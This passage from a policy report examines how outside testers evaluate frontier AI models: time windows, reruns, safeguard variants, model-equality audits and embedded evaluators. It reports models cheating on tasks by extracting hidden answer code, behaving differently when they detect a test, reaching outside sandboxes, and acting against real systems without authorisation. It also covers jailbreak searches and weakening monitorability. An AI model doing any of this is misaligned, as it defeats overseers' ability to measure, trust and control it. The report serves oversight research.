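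The testers first set up access, which for an unreleased model includes security controls and fixing unfamiliar behaviour in the interface. Next, they do elicitation on a small practice set of tasks, choosing the software that lets the model use tools and fixing faults unrelated to the model's ability. They then start six independent runs of each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all.

In theory those runs take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and staff have to repeat some runs. Automated checks and people then look for runs in which the model cheated, several reviewers examine the suspicious ones, and staff correct the scores. METR estimates that the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Ten business days are therefore enough for one such measurement if little goes wrong, with almost no time left for a second line of inquiry.

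Checking for cheating can decide the result. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- Counting the cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40.
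- Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Instead, it used OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. It was hard to tell which successes were genuine, and too few long tasks remained once the doubtful runs were excluded, so faster computers would not have helped much.

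Expert grading adds testing time for every new model. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs, so someone has to read a new set of designs for each model tested.

The last stage is review by the developer. METR drafts its summaries for Anthropic's system cards, Anthropic can review and edit them, and METR signs off on the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR's informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and it reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. A tester with a fixed deadline has to stop testing early enough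 to leave time for this review.

### Longer tasks

A test of long tasks stops being useful once models can finish most of them. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had added harder tasks and put the best public models at up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Experts spent five months building UK AISI's Zero Energy network, and at that rate time horizons would grow about 2.6-fold over the same period.

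The expensive part of testing with long tasks is finding out how long they take people. Running an AI agent on them is often easy, since it usually works several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives an example of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt every task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, or 80 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week, and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

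Without enough long tasks, time horizon estimates become very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She attributes this uncertainty to the small number of very long tasks, and adds that estimates of how long these tasks take humans are more often guesses. The choice of statistical method also matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and those for earlier models by less.

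This is a serious problem for point releases. A tester could spend the full ten days measuring version 5.1 well and still be unable to distinguish it from version 5, because the uncertainty around each figure is far larger than the change.

### Models that reason about being tested

According to METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), AI systems usually detect when someone is testing them, and they behave better as a result. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and testers have to do extra work to find out how much weaker.

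UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, a tester who wanted 100 runs in which that thought did not come up would need about 2,500 runs, more than twice as many as METR used for its whole time-horizon measurement. Even then, the 100 might come from unusually simple scenarios, and a model can treat a situation as a test without writing that it is one.

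Anthropic can look inside its own models for signs that they are aware of being tested. It found that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because the 43% would be harmless if awareness only made the model more careful about formatting, but would undermine much of the audit if awareness kept the model from breaking rules.

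METR has considered several remedies, including building highly realistic simulations, though it is unsure whether this is feasible. Another is to use probes, which look for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity and so need deeper access than sending requests and reading replies. Testers can also read the model's written reasoning, as METR could with Mythos 5.1. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

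Reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable. During UK AISI's pre-deployment tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that let an overseer catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. If written reasoning reveals less, testers will need to use the slower methods more.

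More testing time also helps only up to a point. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-deployment test cannot determine whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. This is one argument for standing access.

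### How many teams the work needs

Suppose five developers each release an update every six weeks, and every update occupies one testing team for four weeks. The number of teams kept fully busy is:

5 × 4 ÷ 6 = 3.3

Assessing about 43 releases a year would take about three and a third teams, so a tester needs at least four. Four teams could complete up to 52 assessments a year. UK AISI studied just over 30 systems in two years, or about 15 a year, though its methods and depth of testing varied.

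Four teams seem to leave a comfortable margin. How well it holds up depends on when the releases arrive.

| Pattern of releases | Teams kept fully busy | Wait before testing starts, with four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Every six weeks per developer, evenly spread | 3.3 | None |
| The same, but one update arrives early, on the same day as another | 3.3 | About 3 days for the second |
| The same average rate, at random times | 3.3 | About 2 weeks on average |
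| All five on one day, with every team free | 3.3 | 4 weeks for the fifth |
| Every three weeks per developer, evenly spread | 6.7 | 8 weeks for a model arriving after 12 weeks, and rising |

When releases come at random, the average wait for a testing team is as long as METR's whole access window. A fifth team would cut it to about three days. Spare capacity is the main reason delays stay short, though it looks wasteful in quiet weeks. Real release dates are neither random nor evenly spaced, and companies that watch each other may release at around the same time. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart, and Opus 5.5 launched on the same day as GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

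If the interval between releases halves, four teams can't catch up, because they finish one assessment a week while five new models arrive every three weeks. After twelve weeks, a new model waits eight weeks for a team, and its developer releases two more versions in that time.

The table assumes that any team can test any model, but biologists can't do the cybersecurity specialists' tests. If the only cybersecurity team needs a week per model and two releases coincide, the second has to wait a week, which is half of a ten-business-day window.

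Testing capacity can also drop suddenly. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents took unauthorised action against real people in July. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that several of its teams worked on tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and that it could resume most evaluations around October 1. The pause does not by itself explain why UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, has sections on the institute's tests of alignment and monitorability.

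In the example, a six-week stop in testing would leave five models untested. Four teams together have only enough spare capacity for one extra assessment every six weeks, so clearing the backlog would take 30 weeks. A sensible tester would skip most of the missed assessments, because newer versions would have replaced the models.

METR already skips some releases, and says its capacity is limited and it can't promise comprehensive coverage. In May 2026, the recent models it listed without a time horizon were Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, all point releases.

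### Fourteen, 30 and 90 days

Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a covered model before trusted partners get it. Officials had earlier considered 90 days. The four-week assessment in the example would fit into 30 days, with two days left for the developer to respond. A 14-day limit would give the government about as much time as METR gets now. That is enough to run existing tests, but one serious fault in the set-up could use up the spare time.

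A 90-day review would give testers time to design new experiments, including the kind that Apollo lacked time for with Opus 4.6. But a developer that updates its model every six weeks would have two newer versions ready before the review ended, and would have to hold all of them back or release fewer, larger updates. Testers might prefer fewer updates because they would have fewer assessments to do, although each would cover a bigger change.

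These comparisons are rough because the order concerns only hacking ability and government evaluators may have more staff and computing power than METR. The most important factor is how much of the period remains once the model works properly on the tester's system.

### The case for short windows

Delaying a release has drawbacks. If a model can find software flaws, defenders must wait for its help in repairing them, while attackers may get similar help from a rival model. When the release is an update, customers also keep using the previous version while they wait. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. If that improvement carries over even partly to real use, customers were using a version more likely to overstep during every week spent testing 5.2.

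The argument that a new version may be safer than its predecessor is the stronger of the two, and people tend to miss it when they compare a release with no release. But someone has to establish that the new version is safer, and an update that improves one behaviour can also increase dangerous ability. Defenders' needs justify giving them early access more than they justify shortening the test, and testers can keep working during a limited preview like the one for GPT-5.6.

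Supporters of short access windows are also right that automated tests run quickly. A model's attack on Zero Energy can take only hours, and METR's thousand runs would fit into a day if nothing broke.

### Which tests can be shortened

Short access windows affect tests with automatically checked answers the least, because a tester can run hundreds of short tasks at once and add computers to finish sooner without changing the result. The same is true of repeating known jailbreaks on a new version. Both kinds of test depend on a working set-up, so testers still need time for elicitation and for reading suspicious runs.

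The length of a search for new jailbreaks affects what it can find. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. A one-hour search that would have broken the older model might find nothing in the newer one, and the developer could mistake that result for strong protection. Shortening biology exercises or alignment tests carries a similar risk, since testers who stop early tend to see less.

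Developers and testers can also do some of the work before the access window opens. They can agree on confidentiality, security controls and the scope of the review months ahead. Between releases, testers can build long tasks and record how long people take to complete them. When OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, it also provided a set-up guide for its coding software and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire, so METR didn't have to start from scratch. Preparation should save even more time for point releases, because much of the set-up from the previous version will often work again.

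Automation has so far done less to speed up the writing of new tests. When METR asked models to design evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. People still have to design the harder tasks needed to test the next update, and they can't do that in ten business days.

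## Whether the tested version is the released version

Testers who have only days often have to start before the developer has finished the model. Their results can be accurate and still describe a different system from the one customers get. The two may differ in their weights, safeguards, or the tools and settings around them.

### Early checkpoints

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, 2026, two weeks before the release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) notes that these checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model" and that SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the released version. OpenAI does not explain in the card how they differ.

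Other testers have had the same problem. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes system cards from 2025 in which METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch. (miclchen compiled the list with AI and spot-checked it.)

Further training usually adds ability, so an early checkpoint may understate what the released model can do. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the Mythos Preview checkpoint it tested before release had not solved Cooling Tower, an industrial simulation that the May checkpoint later completed. If testers find a dangerous ability in an early checkpoint, the final model very probably has it too, but finding none is weaker evidence that the final model has none. Further training can also shift refusals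 and other behaviors in either direction.

(These two sources also settle some unresolved cases in the coverage count. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 before release, so at least 8 of Anthropic's 21 named releases since June 2024 had a government test, not 4.)

### Versions with reduced safeguards

Developers often remove safeguards from a test version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version (METR, 2026). In the GPT-5.5 tests, CAISI's cyber experts used the launch version until it refused, then switched to one that refused less. This let them see where the safeguards took effect and what the model could do without them.

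UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results on the Zero Energy network do not reflect performance with safeguards on. They show what the model itself can do, which matters if someone steals the weights, finds a jailbreak or has special access without filters. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now. But the results don't show that an ordinary customer could get the same help.

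SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows the value of testing several versions. SecureBio got access on October 26, three weeks before release, and tested one checkpoint with different sets of safeguards. In one exercise, an agent had to get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Railfree, with no biological safeguards | 0% |
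| Biology filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biology filters off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards, three configurations | 100% |

A tester with only the production versions would have seen every request refused and missed that this was almost entirely due to the filters. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in this exercise even with the filters off. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and OpenAI gave it updated versions to test a week later. The most useful finding in the report was the first result, which described a version that OpenAI never put on general sale.

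UK AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final set because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration fault. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that this left the public with only "OpenAI’s word" that the model was safe to release.

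This criticism is fair for the cyber safeguards. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its own external red-teaming campaigns. That is evidence that OpenAI fixed known weaknesses, but we don't know whether another six hours of expert work would have produced a new jailbreak. The criticism doesn't affect UK AISI's findings about hacking ability, which did not depend on the filters.

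Even after launch, safeguards can vary between users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply stricter limits to users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester with an ordinary account might therefore see different refusals than a suspected attacker would, and a red teamer whose account is flagged partway through could test under two sets of limits without knowing it.

### Different settings and tools

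GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but runs more computation in parallel before it answers. OpenAI generally treated the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro and tested Pro separately only where it thought the extra computation might matter.

The setting did affect the results of some tests. On questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80%, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which has the same weights, scored 81.67%. A finding that GPT-5.5 was below expert level would therefore not have applied to Pro. On general biochemistry, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 1.35 points and Pro beat it by 8.29, so most of Pro's gain came from the setting rather than the new version. Neither result was alarming in itself. Pro's lead over the experts was tiny, the biochemistry gain was far below the 30% jump that OpenAI had chosen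 as its signal for further investigation, and OpenAI already applied its High safeguards for biology.

Limits on computing have a similar effect. UK AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens when it measures trends. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and all six on every attempt without it. UK AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that it understates what they can do. Capped scores are useful for ranking models, but customers can pay for more tokens and may get more capability than the scores show.

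A tester's software can also change how the model behaves. METR thinks the prompts and task wording in its set-up may have affected how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, so customers using other software might see a different rate.

### Changes after release

Test results for the exact launch version can still go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate system card for an update of October 7, fifteen days after the two models went on sale. Test results from September may not hold for the October versions. The models also kept their names, so readers of a report that refers only to "GPT-6 Sol" can't tell which version the tester used.

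The older models used for comparison can change too. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says that its scores for these models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those it published at launch. The difference between a new model's score and an older model's launch score may therefore reflect updates to the older model as well as the new release.

### Identifiers and hashes

The simplest remedy is a dated identifier for each version. In their 2024 report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI gave exact identifiers for the reference models, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", but none for the early version of o1 that they tested. Readers can therefore identify the reference models more precisely than the model tested. The institutes made no claims about how other versions would perform.

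An identifier would also help explain conflicting results. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, the model completed UK AISI's 32-step network attack in 1 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's post the following month reports 3 of 10. If the two sets of runs used equally capable versions, a gap at least this wide would occur in about 58% of comparisons. Chance could therefore explain the difference, but without identifiers, readers can't rule out that the model changed.

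A cryptographic hash is harder to misuse than a name. It is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. A developer could give testers the hash of the weights being tested and later publish the hash of the released weights. If the hashes match, the tested and released files are the same.

A hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt, filters or default settings, so the developer would need to hash those too. Storing the same weights in a different numerical format changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. Customers also can't see which file is running on the developer's servers. Cryptographers have designed proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, but in one system from 2022, a proof took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image-recognition model.

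Developers can also keep old versions available to testers. If a score changes, the tester can rerun the old version to find out whether the model or the test changed.

### Comparing answers statistically

Outsiders can also look for changes without the developer's help. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a method that needs only the text of a model's answers. A tester could save answers during the access window and compare them with answers from the public service on launch day.

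1. Choose a set of prompts. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens.
2. Collect an average of ten answers per prompt from the reference version and ten from the service, or about 250 from each.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. This gives each pair a similarity score.
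4. Calculate the distance D = S(R,R) + S(A,A) − 2 × S(R,A). Here S(R,R) is the average similarity between two reference answers, S(A,A) between two answers from the service, and S(R,A) between one of each. If the same model wrote all the answers, the mixed pairs are as similar as the others and D is close to zero.
5. Find out how large D becomes by chance, either by drawing both samples from the reference many times or by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two groups. If the real D is larger than 95% of these values, conclude that the versions differ.

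The last step sets the false-alarm rate at 5%. The method assumes that the tester uses the same prompts and sampling settings for both samples, that the answers are independent, and that the reference sample came from the tested version.

| Change | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark | 77.4% (median) |
| A single pass of fine-tuning on Llama-3 8B | Over 50% |
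| Llama-3 8B replaced by Llama-3.1 8B | 76% |
| Llama-3.1 8B replaced by Llama-3.1 70B | 75% |
| Replacement by a model from outside the Llama family | 100% |

Gao and colleagues compared the answers for the three replacements character by character, which makes differences harder to detect. The step from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 is the closest to a point release, and the test would miss it about one time in four, though larger samples would help. The test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a common way to save memory.

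Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, which would produce about 0.3 false alarms among 31 services. The test flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. (Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose services all passed. The team published its code, so others can repeat the audit.)

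Meta publishes Llama's weights, so the team could generate its own reference answers. For a closed model, the reference answers have to come from the developer's service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked unofficial resellers this way and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from the official model's on two benchmarks.

Newer methods try to detect when a service swaps in another model for only some of its answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports detecting such swaps better than earlier tests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also allows for legitimate differences in how companies run the same model. Its audit met its false-alarm target on all 26 honest services and needed a few hundred requests to detect a swap affecting 10% of answers. Neither method is easy to apply to Claude or GPT, because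 the 2025 test is designed for open-weight models and API-TAIL requires some scoring on the auditor's own hardware.

### What a difference or a match means

A detected difference is not evidence of greater danger. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.392) between the distance between services and the gap in their coding accuracy. Some services worded their answers very differently but were almost equally bad at the task. A safety improvement can also set off the test. OpenAI raised GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals from 2.1% to 100% in SecureBio's exercise, which greatly changed the model's answers to those requests.

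A match covers only the prompts the tester tried, and *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating it as proof that a company is serving the right model. If a developer weakened its cyber filter, continuations of Wikipedia articles would probably look the same. To notice the change, the tester would have to include requests that the filter ought to catch.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A tester who repeats the comparison every week for 20 weeks at a 5% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model never changes. At a 1% rate, the chance falls to 18%, but the tester will miss more real changes.

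These comparisons are therefore most useful for deciding, with little effort, when to test again. If one shows a change, the tester can rerun its hacking, biology and jailbreak tests on the current version. CAISI could do this under its existing agreements, without waiting for the developer to announce an update.

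## Standing government access to models

A tester can detect that a model has changed by comparing its launch-day answers with ones saved earlier, but only after customers have it. Standing access would let a government institute examine updates earlier and more often, without waiting for the developer to offer each one. It can mean anything from an account that never expires to inspectors with desks in the developer's office. Private evaluators have had the most extensive access so far, and began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. It is unclear whether any government has staff stationed at a developer.

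### Four forms of standing access

| Form | What the tester sees | When | What it can do with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent account | Every released version, ideally with older versions and copies without safeguards | From release day or just before | Ask for a fix, warn likely targets, decide whether a full test is worthwhile |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of a model still in training | Weeks or months before release | Warn the developer while it can still retrain, and start writing harder tests |
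| Internal models | Models that staff use and the public may never get | From the start of internal use | Press for limits on staff use, closer monitoring or better protection of the weights |
| Stationed evaluators | Training data, monitoring records, decisions and staff, as well as models | Continuously | Raise the problem with engineers the same day, and tell the agency if nothing happens |

Access alone gives an institute no power over a release. Under today's voluntary agreements, an institute with all four forms of access would still have to persuade the developer to act.

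To be worth having, a permanent account would need to let the tester switch off the filters and go back to old versions for comparison. Any customer can already buy the released version, but only with the filters on. Those filters made Fable 5.1 a poor substitute when UK AISI missed testing Mythos 5.1.

Testing checkpoints gives the developer the most time to act on a finding, although later training can change the result. Access to internal models lets evaluators test models that the company never releases, which pre-deployment tests cannot cover. Evaluators stationed at the company can also examine how the company itself works. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of whether a company's monitors cover every place where its models run, which nobody can learn by sending requests to a model.

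### What continuing access found in 2025

The best public evidence on continuing government access comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on September 12, 2025. Both describe long-running work with CAISI and UK AISI.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and other software on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access, which helped it learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and pose as the user on other websites.

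CAISI at first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. After further analysis, it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A team with a fixed deadline could easily have stopped at the first judgement and reported the flaws as harmless.

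UK AISI began working with OpenAI in May 2025 on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came out in July and August. OpenAI deliberately did not tie the work to a single launch. It gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections during testing so that UK AISI could examine the others separately.

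The teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its filters. UK AISI's view was that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. (The testers could carry on because OpenAI had turned off its account bans for them.)

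Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect jailbreaks, and kept supplying newer ones. Testers could see the score a filter gave each request, so they could tell whether an attack was getting closer to succeeding. They found weaknesses before and after release. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than fix only that flaw. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. A team is more likely to build such a tool if it expects to use it again.

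Both companies chose what to publish about themselves, so the accounts probably favour them. However, UK AISI publicly welcomed the posts, and NIST (2025) credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". OpenAI's view that continuing work can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations" is a judgement, because neither company compared the results with those of a one-off test. The ChatGPT Agent case does support that view.

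Nearly all the flaws concerned safeguards and product security, which are only part of what outside testers examine, so the accounts provide little evidence on whether standing access would improve measurements of models' hacking or biology skills. A close relationship also did not guarantee good access the next time, as UK AISI found when it could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

The American agreements of 2026 let CAISI assess models before and after release. That would be consistent with CAISI having a permanent account, but NIST does not mention one in its announcement.

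### Evaluators inside the companies

For a month in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR used this access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would pursue aims of their own. The exercise showed that four competitors would accept the same outside examiner, though only for a single assessment.

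In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with "employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment on September 12. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

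Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have space in Anthropic's offices, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and speak directly to staff.

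OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
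| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints and records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits |
| Transluce, a research group | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

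Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Both are right, since the evaluators come for six weeks to look at one set of tests, which is narrower than an employee's normal access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's own access as "scoped". Still, these evaluators can see training runs and unreleased models, which is more than a typical pre-deployment tester gets.

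In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed putting such arrangements into law. The legislation it outlines has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the general pace of development. A legal duty to host evaluators would matter most when a company wanted them to leave. The evaluators Amodei had in mind in September were outside organisations such as METR, so a government could adopt his proposal without putting its own staff in a lab.

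### Harm before release

The deepest argument for standing access is that a model can do harm before it has any customers. In January 2025, METR made this case in a post called *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing before sale suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the person who buys the product. METR described three ways in which a powerful AI model could endanger other people while still inside the company:

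- Somebody steals the weights or the methods for making them.
- An employee misuses the model.
- The model pursues unintended goals during training or internal use, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

A test just before release comes too late to prevent misuse or misbehaviour that has already happened, and does little to stop theft. METR also observed that training is harder to undo than a release. A company can withdraw a model from sale, but it still has weights that someone could steal. METR compared powerful AI with nuclear technology and dangerous pathogens, for which society requires strong security long before anyone uses them.

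That comparison is about security. METR recommended earlier tests, better forecasts of model capabilities, tighter internal monitoring, and more disclosure, and thought pre-deployment testing was probably still necessary. It did not propose government inspectors, but a government institute with access to checkpoints and internal models could do some of the earlier testing and check security claims that outsiders now have to take on trust.

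In early 2025 the argument was largely about what might happen. It now has a real case behind it, OpenAI's 2026 cyber test in which an unreleased model reached external systems (the Hugging Face incident, named after the company affected). Apollo Research argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. (Apollo has an interest here, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this.)

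The incident doesn't prove that an on-site outside evaluator would have prevented it. OpenAI's own staff were running that test, and an outsider might have questioned the network settings beforehand or might have missed the same fault. The case is stronger evidence for starting tests earlier than for having government staff run them. It also doesn't support giving testers a permanent account for released versions, since they couldn't have used it to examine the model before release.

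### Repeating tests on every update

A permanent account also makes it quicker to test updates. Once an institute has automated tests that work with a developer's models, it can rerun them on the next update within days, without having to negotiate access, agree on security controls or repair its set-up each time.

Tests still go out of date, as METR found when its hardest tasks could not set an upper limit for Mythos 5. Standing access does not produce harder tasks, though checkpoints would give an institute early warning that it needed them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's evaluators that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

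### How old outside evidence can get

Suppose a developer releases a new version every six weeks, and a government institute tests every third one. The institute tests version 1 on release in week 0, skips versions 2 and 3, and tests version 4 in week 18.

| Weeks | Version on sale | Last version tested | Age of the evidence by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 1 | 1 | 6 weeks |
| 6–12 | 2 | 1 | 12 weeks |
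| 12–18 | 3 | 1 | 18 weeks |

Just before the next test, the newest outside evidence is 18 weeks old and covers a model two versions behind the current one. For 12 of those 18 weeks, customers are using a version that the institute has never examined. If the institute takes four weeks to publish its results, as the American and British institutes did after the upgraded Sonnet came out in 2024, the public has to rely on the old findings until week 22.

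Irregular testing makes this worse. Suppose the institute still tests a third of releases on average, but which ones it tests depends on chance, such as whether a team is free. About 30% of the gaps between tests would then be longer than 18 weeks, and about 9% would be longer than 36. The average age of the evidence on any given day would rise from 9 weeks to 15, although the institute would do the same amount of work.

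With a permanent account, the institute could run its automated tests on each release, so the results would never be more than six weeks old. Weekly runs would cut this to one week and could also catch changes the developer made without a new version number. Results from expert biology exercises and manual attacks on the safeguards, which need people to run them, would still be up to 18 weeks old.

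A real case resembles the invented one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and assessed the models that Anthropic had on July 15, sixteen weeks earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The delay made the review much less useful as an early warning, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 by the time the public read it, and released Mythos 5.2 four days later.

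On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October, based on evidence that was only weeks old. METR could collect that evidence because Anthropic had given it extensive access to non-public information. Such access can therefore produce timely findings as well as late reviews of old reports.

### Theft and trade secrets

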